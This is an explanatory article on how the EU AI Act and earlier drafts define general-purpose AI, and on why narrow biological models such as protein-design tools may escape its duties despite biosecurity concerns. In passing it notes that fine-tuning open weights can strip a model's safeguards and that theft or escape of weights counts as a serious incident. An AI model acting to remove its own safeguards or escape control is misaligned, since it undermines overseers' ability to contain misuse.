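# How laws define general-purpose AI, and which hazardous scientific models the definitions leave out

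## What the definitions decide, and the models at stake

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task. Several laws now impose duties on developers who release such models. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Whether a developer has duties under these laws depends first on whether its model meets the legal definition, which is based mostly on breadth, the range of tasks the model can do.

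A chatbot such as ChatGPT passes any test of that kind, because it drafts letters, writes software, summarises contracts and explains medical results, and people keep finding new uses for it. A protein-design model does only a few things, all with proteins. The chatbot is the obvious worry for fraud or disinformation, but the protein model may matter more for biological weapons. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead argued that chatbots might help novices reach knowledge that experts already have, whereas some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. He added that most such tools present limited risk and that nobody had yet published a risk assessment of them, so his concern was with what a few models might do.

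### Models, parameters and training compute

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, and most current models get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The simplest case fits on a sheet of paper. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, describe a teacher who plots the heights and weights of twenty students and draws the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. When a twenty-first student joins the class, the teacher reads a predicted weight off the line. That line is a model, and two numbers fix it, the slope *a* and the intercept *b*:

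weight = *a* × height + *b*

Those two numbers are its parameters, and choosing them to fit the twenty points is its training.

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI, works on the same principle with far more numbers. Layers of simple processing units pass signals forward, and engineers call the strength of each connection between units a weight (confusingly, after the example above). During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over a huge number of examples. The network's parameters are its weights and some added constants like *b*. ESM3, a family of protein models, has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*).

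Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples the total. FLOPS, which people writing about these laws regularly confuse with FLOP, is a measure of speed in operations per second. Officials in both the EU and the United States have used 10²³ FLOP as a threshold. A processor that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform that many.

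Regulators like the compute figure because the developer knows it and because it has predicted the capability of language models well. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who wrote commentaries on legal definitions of general-purpose AI for the policy programme Aspen Digital, point out that better data and designs also raise capability without extra compute. Halstead expects the link between compute and risk to be even weaker for biological tools, which differ from one another much more than language models do.

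### Broad models, narrow models, and the ones in biology and chemistry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, makes the usual distinction between general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks, and narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess.

That line is less clear in the sciences. Researchers can adapt a model that predicts the shape of a protein to predict which proteins interact, find where a small molecule will bind, or design new peptides. The report therefore classes AlphaFold 3, a predictor of molecular structures, and Evo 2, a model of DNA, as general-purpose AI. In its 2025 guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, instead treated the ability to generate language as the main sign of generality. A model can thus count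 as broad because it does many tasks within one field, or as narrow because it works only in that field. The term "narrow scientific model" follows the second approach and means a model that developers train on data from one scientific field to do tasks in that field.

Biological models are the narrow scientific models that learn mainly from biological sequences or structures. They usually take a partial description of a molecule and either complete it or make a prediction about it. ESM3, for example, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. The user supplies what is known and masks the rest, and the model fills in the gaps. It can complete a fragment of a sequence or generate a candidate protein from a few keywords about function. Other models do similar work with DNA, and chemical models propose small molecules, which include most drugs, or predict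 properties such as toxicity. The users are mostly researchers in fields like vaccine development and cancer therapy. They need scientific knowledge and some programming skill, although chat interfaces are making the tools easier to use. Many of the designs fail in the laboratory, so the output is a list of candidates to test.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Developers can keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it requests, which lets them watch for abuse, refuse some users, fix faults for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

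A developer cannot undo the publication of a model. A hosting site such as GitHub or Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop many casual visitors, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them and post them elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model or make them install a fix. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on new data. This can remove its safeguards, and one person can then pass the altered copy to thousands of others.

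Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They discuss the benefits of open weights as carefully as the dangers. Open weights let researchers with small budgets study and extend models they could never afford to train, and let institutions with sensitive data run models on their own premises.

They observe that the largest open-weight language models need so much computing power and skill to run and adapt that mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them. They do not discuss what this means for biology, where small scientific models lack that protection. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, keeps the two larger versions on its own servers behind a safety filter, but people can download the 1.4-billion-parameter version for free and, as Qureshi and colleagues stress, run it on their own machines. Most biological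 tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because biomedical scientists have strong norms of sharing their work. After these models are released, a legal duty on the developer can do little good.

### From intended purpose to breadth

The Commission modeled its first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, on EU product-safety law, in which a product's purpose determines its maker's obligations. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must comply with one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams, even if the material is identical, so the declared use determines what engineers test.

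The draft applied the same logic to software. It defined an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intended, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Software for sorting job applications was high-risk because of its purpose. Its provider only had to test it for that purpose, so a check for bias against protected groups might be enough.

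These rules did not work for large language models, which have no particular purpose. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, ten months before the draft appeared. Its successor, GPT-4, could play chess, though poorly. OpenAI had not set out to train it for that, and Boine and Rolnick think it learned the game from descriptions in its training text. They also cite researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A regulator can test COMPAS against that job because its vendor sells it only for that purpose, but nobody had declared it as a purpose of the language model.

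Leaving all the responsibility with whoever chooses the use would also have caused problems. Lenhart and colleagues consider a teacher who uses a language model to assess students. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and it is unclear whether the school then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the paperwork that requires, even though it knows nothing about how the model was made. The original developer cannot foresee every classroom use.

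OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, while the draft was still going through the legislature, and the gap became obvious. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, a term that roughly means any broad and adaptable model. The Council, which represents member governments, worried about the effect on young European firms and preferred a code of conduct. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier burdens on the most capable models, and the negotiators agreed on a tiered scheme. Boine and Rolnick, writing before the bargaining ended, compared the new provisions to a square peg in a round hole, because the rest of the text was still based on end uses.

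There are reasons to define general-purpose AI by breadth. Many businesses build on one broad model, and Tse and colleagues describe how a flaw in it can surface in all their products at once. Those businesses also need information that only the original developer has. But these reasons concern how widely a model is used, and have little to do with how bad its worst misuse could be.

The older, purpose-based route does not cover the hazardous scientific models either. Halstead explains that the Act's list of high-risk systems is based on intended uses, that no developer of a biological tool intends it for weapons, and that the list does not include weapons capability anyway. On his reading, biological tools fell outside both of the Act's main sets of requirements.

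### Duties at release

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market, that is, first makes it available in the EU. The text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a free download can count. A provider can publish a broad model, weights included, once it has documented the model, informed the firms that build on it and met a few further obligations. Heavier duties apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues note that a typical way to meet those duties would be to restrict access.

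A model can fall outside the definition without any safety check. Its provider then owes none of these duties, so this part of the Act does not require the provider to look for hazards.

### Two kinds of error

A definition based on breadth can cover models that pose little danger. For example, if a start-up trains a modest chatbot for a regional language, the chatbot may well count as general-purpose, and the start-up would then have to spend time and money preparing documents. The lighter rules for open-source models remove part of this burden.

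The opposite error is to miss a narrow but hazardous model. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A model with more uses has more ways of going wrong, so breadth is a fair guide to probability, but it is a poor guide to severity. The Act makes the omission worse by requiring a model to count as general-purpose before anyone can class it as a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues call the result a "regulatory blind spot", because a model can be dangerous enough for the duties on systemic-risk models yet too narrow for even the lighter duties on general-purpose models. In Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, Hopkins similarly reads the Commission's guidance as covering, in essence, large language models.

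Adams, Lenhart's co-author, thinks that some misses are unavoidable. He argues that no definition in a fast-moving field will capture every risk, so a regulator has to decide whether dealing with 80% of them is good enough or whether to spend a lot more on the unusual cases. Accepting 80% is sensible when the remaining risks are minor, but much less so if they include a model that could help someone design a pathogen. How likely that is remains in dispute.

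Simply lowering the bar for breadth would repeat the first error on a larger scale. If Halstead is right that most biological tools carry limited risk, a broader definition would mainly add low-risk ones. Unlike leading chatbots, which a few companies build, these tools come from research groups in many countries with fairly small budgets. Halstead warns that some of these groups might move to escape regulation.

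Rules for broad models may still affect narrow ones indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI agents that can already operate specialised biological tools for less skilled users. A safeguard on such an agent could block a dangerous request, but it would not stop a trained biologist from downloading the tool and running it without the agent.

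## The European Union's definition, word by word

A scientific model carries duties at release under the AI Act only if it fits one long sentence, Article 3, point 63. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *General-purpose AI models*, splits that sentence into four parts. A general-purpose AI model is:

- an AI model, "including where" its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale";
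- that "displays significant generality";
- that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however it reaches the market, and that others can integrate "into a variety of downstream systems or applications";
- unless people have so far used it only for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market.

The definition drew heavy criticism when the final text came out, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Most of the definition's key words are themselves undefined. A provider has to work out from the context how much generality is significant and how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

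### Reading the four parts

Article 3 defines an AI system but has no entry for "AI model" on its own. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and point 63 describes the language model inside it. A university group that publishes the weights of a protein model with a few scripts has usually released a model, not a system.

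In self-supervised training, the answers come from the data itself. For example, the developer hides a word in a sentence and trains the model to restore it, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Some papers on the Act mistakenly list self-supervision as a condition for being a general-purpose model. The words "including where" introduce it only as an example, so a model trained in another way can also qualify. According to recital 97, developers typically train these models by various methods, including reinforcement learning. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe the definition as retaining "the method of production". The definition does still mention self-supervision, but a reader could wrongly conclude from their summary that the Act requires it.

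The article requires "significant generality" without specifying which kind of generality counts or how to measure it. A model could be general in the kinds of data it handles, the subjects it covers or the number of things people can do with it. The word "significant" at least rules out a model with only a little versatility, such as a spam filter that also sorts newsletters.

"Competently performing" excludes tasks that a model attempts but does badly, so GPT-4's poor chess would probably not count. The Act does not say how to measure competence. A regulator could compare a model with an ordinary office worker at drafting a letter, but not at predicting the shape of a protein, because nobody can do that unaided.

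Integration is the easiest condition to meet, because anyone with the weights, or with paid access to the model over the internet, can build it into other software. The only part that is hard to meet is "variety". A protein model might go into software for vaccine research, industrial enzymes and crop science. These are a variety of applications if counted by industry, but a single application if counted by subject.

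### How the wording changed

The Commission's first draft based duties on a system's intended purpose and did not define general-purpose AI. A revision then excluded broad systems. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the revision's recital 70a, under which systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition or translation, have no intended purpose. Their developers would therefore have had very few duties.

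In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed instead that providers of general-purpose AI be required to follow the Act's articles on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. In *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, industry associations led by the software lobby BSA objected that this was a "fundamental departure" from the law's original objective and would threaten the uptake of AI in Europe.

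The Council settled its position that December. Its definition, reprinted in Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin's *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), covered any system that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, pattern detection and question answering. The paper suggests that the definition might include even simple methods like linear regression, which the teacher used to fit a straight line to her students' heights and weights. The definition would probably have excluded her line because she meant it for one job, but a program that fits lines to anybody's data does detect patterns for general use. The paper also cites a survey in which 45% of European start-ups called their systems general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% were unsure.

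Whether the definition covered a protein model would have depended on its provider's stated intent. A provider that offered the model only for protein research could have argued that this was not a generally applicable function, however versatile or dangerous the model was.

The European Parliament adopted a different text in June 2023. Its *AI act* defines a "foundation model" as one trained "on broad data at scale", designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The models behind ChatGPT and the leading image generators would have met all three conditions. Under recital 60e, a foundation model could handle only one kind of data, so being limited to protein sequences would not by itself have excluded a model. But the definition also required broad data and a design for generality, and a model built for proteins has neither in the ordinary sense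 of those words.

In recital 60g, Parliament explicitly excluded models that developers built for a "more limited set of applications" and that nobody can turn to many other kinds of task, reasoning that they are easier to interpret and so behave less unpredictably. This holds for a small model with a handful of inputs, but a large protein model is a neural network with up to billions of weights and is about as hard to interpret as a language model. Unpredictability is also the wrong test, because the worry is that such a model might do exactly what a malicious user asks.

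Spain, which took over the talks and led them to their end, merged the two positions in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November. (A trilogue is a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission.) The note defined a general-purpose AI model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". It dropped the references to broad data and design for generality. It added self-supervised training, which neither earlier definition had mentioned, but only as an example after the words "including when". Of all the drafts, this one gave the fewest grounds for excluding a protein model, because little besides the range of tasks mattered.

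Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) summarizes the provisional deal that negotiators reached in December and gives examples of the "distinctive tasks": generating video, text or images, conversing, computing and writing computer code. The final text of 2024 changes "distinctive" to "distinct", probably to correct the English. It also has the phrase "displays significant generality", which the November note lacked. The phrase could require something beyond a wide range of tasks, or it could restate the same idea. If it is a separate requirement, a protein model that met the November definition could still fall outside the final one.

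In July 2026 Parliament and Council amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is now in force. In Article 3, the regulation rewrote point 14, on safety components, and added two definitions of company size. It left point 63 unchanged from 2024. That is little evidence of whether the legislators were content with point 63, because the amendments were mainly meant to make the Act simpler to implement.

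### What the recitals add

Recitals are not binding. They can help to interpret an article whose wording is ambiguous, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Because "significant generality" is ambiguous, recitals 97 to 99 matter more in practice than their legal status suggests.

Under recital 97, the definition should follow the "key functional characteristics" of these models, above all their generality and their capability across a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a definition depends on what a model can do and does not favor text or any particular neural network design.

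Recital 98 contains the only number. It treats a model's parameter count as one possible indication of generality. A model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality and performing a wide range of distinct tasks. Read literally, this would include many scientific models, since even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and the recital makes no exception for any kind of data.

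A provider could fairly answer that the number of parameters limits how much a model can learn, but a developer can use a billion of them for one narrow skill. The article requires a model to be general in fact, and a rule of thumb in a recital cannot replace that requirement. A regulator could reply that the legislators must have meant the figure to have some legal effect. The figure is probably best understood as a presumption that evidence about the particular model can overturn.

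Recital 99 points the other way. It names large generative models as a "typical example", because they allow "flexible generation of content" in forms such as text, audio, images or video. People read, hear or watch all four of these forms, though a lawyer could also call a protein sequence content, since it is a string of letters that a model generates. The words "typical" and "such as" keep the class open to other models, but they do not suggest that the legislators had molecules in mind.

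### What counts as a distinct task

Uuk and Gutierrez worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Tamkin at Stanford University. They compared the Council's definition with rival proposals and found that nearly all of them separated general from narrow AI by counting functions, tasks or purposes, but that none gave a way to tell one task from the next. They also compared four approaches, looking for one that would be practical for companies, flexible enough for every kind of AI and able to last as the technology changed.

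Proteins make a good test of these approaches. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Structure prediction starts from the chain's sequence and gives its shape, while sequence design starts from a desired shape and proposes a chain that should fold into it. The inputs and outputs are reversed, and the user's aim differs, since prediction describes an existing protein and design can produce a new one. Even so, the two could be called one task in two directions, because both depend on the same relation between sequence and shape.

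**Quantity.** The simplest approach is to count how many tasks on a list a system can do. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a policy organisation, had proposed an official EU list. A system would count as general-purpose if it could reasonably be foreseen to do perhaps ten or more of the tasks without substantial modification. No such list existed, and the candidates that Uuk and colleagues examined differed greatly in what counted as a task. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, in which recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks. It also has a shorter list of 300 activities under headings such as analysing data. BIG-bench, a test for language models, has 213 tasks, from identifying legal chess moves to answering questions that probe social biases.

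If recommending and advising count as two tasks, structure prediction and sequence design clearly do too. The list of 300 might put both under one heading, and a protein model could do almost none of the tasks in BIG-bench. Protein scientists could list ten tasks within their own field. The count therefore depends on who compiles the list, and a fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

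The second approach, performance, counts only tasks that a system does well, as measured by benchmarks. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but that task would not count because the program would do it badly. Of the approaches, this one is closest to the word "competently" in the final text. Scientists test the two protein tasks separately. They compare a predicted structure with one determined in a laboratory, and they check whether the real molecule made from a designed sequence folds as planned. The separate tests are some evidence that the tasks are distinct. They also show that a model can be competent at one and weak at the other, since many designs fail in the laboratory. Neither test has an agreed legal pass mark, and Uuk and colleagues warn that, to avoid scrutiny, developers might understate what their systems can do.

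**Adaptability** is how easily a system learns something new from a few examples, an instruction or a little further training. A face-recognition system can recognise faces and is useless without an image of one. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon set up the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right prompts could make it do everything else GPT-3 could do.

If a model is judged by the tasks it can be adapted to, there is a fairly strong case for counting protein models as general-purpose. Researchers have already adapted structure predictors to several other tasks, such as designing peptides. But protein models cannot be adapted to unrelated tasks such as drafting contracts, so whether they qualify depends on whether the new tasks may all come from one subject. This approach also has less legal support than it did in 2023. Parliament's wording was "can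 be adapted to", while the law refers to what a model is "capable of" performing, which suggests judging the model as the provider releases it.

**Emergence.** Larger models sometimes acquire abilities that smaller ones of the same design lack. Uuk and colleagues cite research that found more than 100 examples in language models, including modified arithmetic and knowledge of Hinduism. Emergence makes a system hard to confine to a fixed purpose, because even its developer may not know everything it can do. But it gives odd results as a way of telling tasks apart. If a model trained only to predict structures turned out to design sequences as well, the second ability would be emergent and would be evidence of generality. If the model had been trained on both tasks from the start, the same ability would not be evidence of generality. Uuk and colleagues rate emergence as a poor criterion because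 a system without emergent abilities can still be general-purpose.

They recommended that the EU set a threshold for each of the four approaches and treat passing any one as enough to qualify, although they thought the approaches worked best together. An adaptable protein model could qualify under that rule. They also wanted to exclude narrow systems, to avoid burdening the makers of simpler and more predictable software, but did not discuss models that are versatile within a narrow subject.

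Wang and colleagues consider a model general-purpose if its developer trained it for no specific task beyond the one that self-supervision requires, so their definition does not involve counting tasks. To restore missing words in arbitrary sentences, a language model has to build an internal representation, which encodes words as numbers in a way that captures how they relate to one another. It then uses that representation for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Fine-tuning the model for a single task does not make it narrow, because the representation remains.

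Under this view, it hardly matters whether structure prediction and sequence design are one task or two. If a developer trains a model to restore hidden parts of proteins, and the resulting representation serves both uses, the model looks general. If the developer instead trains it on pairs of sequences and known structures, it has a defined task with right answers and looks task-specific. Two models with similar abilities could therefore be classified differently because of how they were trained.

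This view is hard to import into the Act because it treats the training method as a defining feature, while point 63 mentions it only as an example. It also does not clearly include protein models. The paper acknowledges that some self-supervised systems are for specific tasks, and it describes general-purpose AI as able to handle many kinds of data. The paper also concludes that models make poor targets for regulation and that laws should address uses and impacts. That proposal would do little where the feared use is a weapon, because the person building one will not follow rules about its use.

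### Across fields or within one

The disputes about tasks rest on a question the article doesn't settle, which is whether a model must be general across fields or can be general within one. A protein model that predicts structures, designs sequences and estimates how mutations affect function does a wide range of things if generality within one field is enough, but only one kind of thing if the model must be general across fields.

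The drafting history and the examples support the cross-field reading. People in almost any job might use any of the abilities on the December 2023 list of tasks, and any of the forms of content in recital 99. If "significant generality" adds something to "a wide range of distinct tasks", it most naturally adds breadth of subject. This reading also fits the reason for regulating models at all, which is that firms in many sectors use them.

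Its supporters can add that the within-field reading has no obvious stopping point, because a single subject can always be divided into many tasks. A weather model predicts rain, wind and temperature for farmers, airlines and power companies. A chess program plays, analyses other people's games and composes puzzles. Under this reading, hardly any software would count as narrow.

The first argument for the within-field reading is that the article mentions neither fields nor kinds of data. Parliament had wanted the definition to require broad data, but the final text does not, so a provider who argues that protein data are too narrow is relying on a condition that the legislators left out. Recital 98 does not distinguish between kinds of data either.

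To the claim that a protein model only fills in missing parts of proteins, defenders of this reading can also reply that a language model only predicts the next piece of text. If translation and programming are distinct tasks although one operation produces both, structure prediction and sequence design can be distinct tasks too. Text can be about anything, so a model that masters it gains access to every field, while a protein model is limited to proteins. That difference explains why language models are general, but it doesn't show that other models can't be.

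Article 1 of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, includes a high level of protection of health and safety among the law's aims. EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and objectives, and excluding a model that could help someone make a pathogen is hard to reconcile with the health and safety aim. But a court cannot use an objective to add a hazard test to a definition that has none. Article 1 also aims to support innovation, which a court could cite in favour of leaving small research tools alone.

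A model that only predicts structures is probably outside the definition on either reading, because it does one job. The within-field reading matters most for a protein model that completes, predicts and designs. A regulator could make a respectable case from the wording for including such a model, but its provider could make a somewhat better case from the history for leaving it out.

No court appears to have ruled on point 63. The duties that depend on it began to apply only in August 2025, so disputes have had little time to reach a judge. For now, the closest thing to an official interpretation is the Commission's non-binding guidance, whose test of training compute and type of output supports the cross-field reading.

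## What the European definition triggers when a model is released

A general-purpose model brings few duties under the AI Act while it stays inside the laboratory that made it, because most duties begin when a provider places the model on the market. The provider's duties then depend on the licence and on whether the Act classes the model as a systemic risk.

### Placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether it charges or not. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025; from here on, the Guidelines) list several ways to do this, including uploading the model's weights to a public repository, offering access through an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests), copying the model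 onto a customer's machines, and building it into a chatbot or phone app.

A model can count as released even if it never leaves the company, if the company uses it for work that is essential to a product or service it supplies to others. A drug company that kept a general-purpose model entirely to itself could therefore have duties.

The provider is normally the body that developed the model, even if another company runs the repository. When a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is large. It doesn't matter where the developer is based. If an American laboratory supplies its model only to an American software firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe, the Commission would treat the laboratory as the provider. If the laboratory had clearly ruled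 out the EU market, the software firm would be the provider instead.

Many developers of scientific models are universities or non-profit institutes, so the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act does not define, matters for them. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, for guidance on placing products on the market. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit body can act in such a context, depending on how regularly it supplies the goods and what it intends. A company that gives away a model to attract customers clearly meets the condition, while a doctoral student who posts weights alongside a paper probably doesn't. There are arguments both ways for an institute that releases a new version every year with industrial partners.

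A footnote in the Guidelines suggests that the Commission is inclined to leave academic work alone. According to the footnote, officials dropped several small models from their reference examples because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of what officials thought the Act should cover.

### The exclusions for research

Point 63 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) similarly exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Neither exemption applies once a developer has published the weights.

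Article 2(6) has no such time limit. It exempts a model from the whole Act if its developer made it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. A generous reading could exempt many biological models even if they met the definition of a general-purpose model. A university that built a protein model for other scientists could say that research was the model's only purpose.

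The word "sole" makes the exclusion hard to qualify for, though. Pharmaceutical companies use protein models to develop products, and a developer who invites that use has a purpose beyond research. A developer could support its claim to the exclusion by limiting the licence to research, but it would then lose the open-source exemption described below. The exclusion also has no hazard criterion, so it would apply to dangerous and harmless research models on the same terms.

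### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 gives the provider four duties. The provider must document the model's design, training, testing and test results, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. It must also inform firms that want to build on the model about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before release.

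The legislators had chatbots in mind, and the copyright policy that Article 53 requires might be short for a protein model trained on public scientific databases. The article also requires the provider to report the tests it ran, but it does not require a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Bringing a biological model within the definition would therefore add paperwork, but it would require a safety check only if the model also counted as posing a systemic risk.

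### What an open-source release changes

The Act relaxes these duties for open-source models on the grounds that they help research and are already fairly transparent. The provider does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so their providers must meet every duty.

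To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the Commission interprets this strictly. A licence fails if it:

- permits only non-commercial or research use;
- forbids people to pass the model on;
- requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
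- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Charging for access also ends the exemption. A provider loses it by offering free academic use but charging companies, or by hosting the model only on its own website and making users pay or watch advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. Providers can sell optional support without losing the exemption.

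The Commission accepts a licence as open source even if it bans uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A provider may also verify users' identities before they download the model. A developer of a biological model could therefore prohibit work on weapons and keep the exemption. This ban may deter a company with a legal department, but it will not deter someone already planning a serious crime.

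A university that restricts its general-purpose model to research because it fears misuse must provide the full documentation, unless Article 2(6) exempts it entirely. Oddly, it would have to provide less if it allowed everybody to do almost anything with the model.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 sets the heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission counts cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights as serious incidents. It also considers the model's life to begin with the main training run, so providers have to deal with risks long before release. One way for them to show that they comply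 is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed.

Under one of Article 51's two routes, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the 10²³ FLOP in the Guidelines' general test.

A provider that expects its model to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but must prove it. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

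The other route is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It has had this power since August 2025. Under Annex XIII, it should consider the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of evaluations and the number of users.

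Point (d) is the most interesting part of the annex for scientific models. It refers to the state of the art for each modality and gives "biological sequences" as an example of a type of input and output. The Commission could therefore assess whether a biological model is among the most capable of its own kind, without comparing it to a chatbot, and could designate it even if it was trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

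But Article 51 begins with the words "a general-purpose AI model", so the Commission must establish that a model meets point 63 before it can use the annex. The definition of systemic risk has the same restriction. It covers foreseeable harm to public health and public security that can spread at scale, which fits the fear about pathogen design fairly well, but the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

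The annex does give some support to the view that a model can be general within one field, because mentioning biological sequences would serve little purpose if no model that handles them could qualify. Defenders of the cross-field reading answer that a language model might also read and write DNA. The mention would then apply to that model, not to one that handles only DNA.

### Four models compared

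The table assumes that no research exclusion applies, that the open model's licence qualifies, and that neither of the first two models poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed general-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed | Model outside the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Information for firms that build on it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
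| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes, if it meets the compute threshold | No |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes | No |

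Other parts of the Act can affect a model in the last column, but they mostly apply to AI systems and their uses, and model weights alone are usually not a system.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates for these rules. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, a requirement that would cover a chat interface attached to a protein model. Duties on high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

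The medical-device rules are the most likely to affect a narrow scientific model. A company whose diagnostic software includes a model that predicts the effects of mutations may have to manage the software's risks. But it would be checking whether patients get reliable results, not whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. None of these rules would require the developer of a freely downloadable biological model to look for that kind of misuse before release.

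### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Providers that released a model before that date have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

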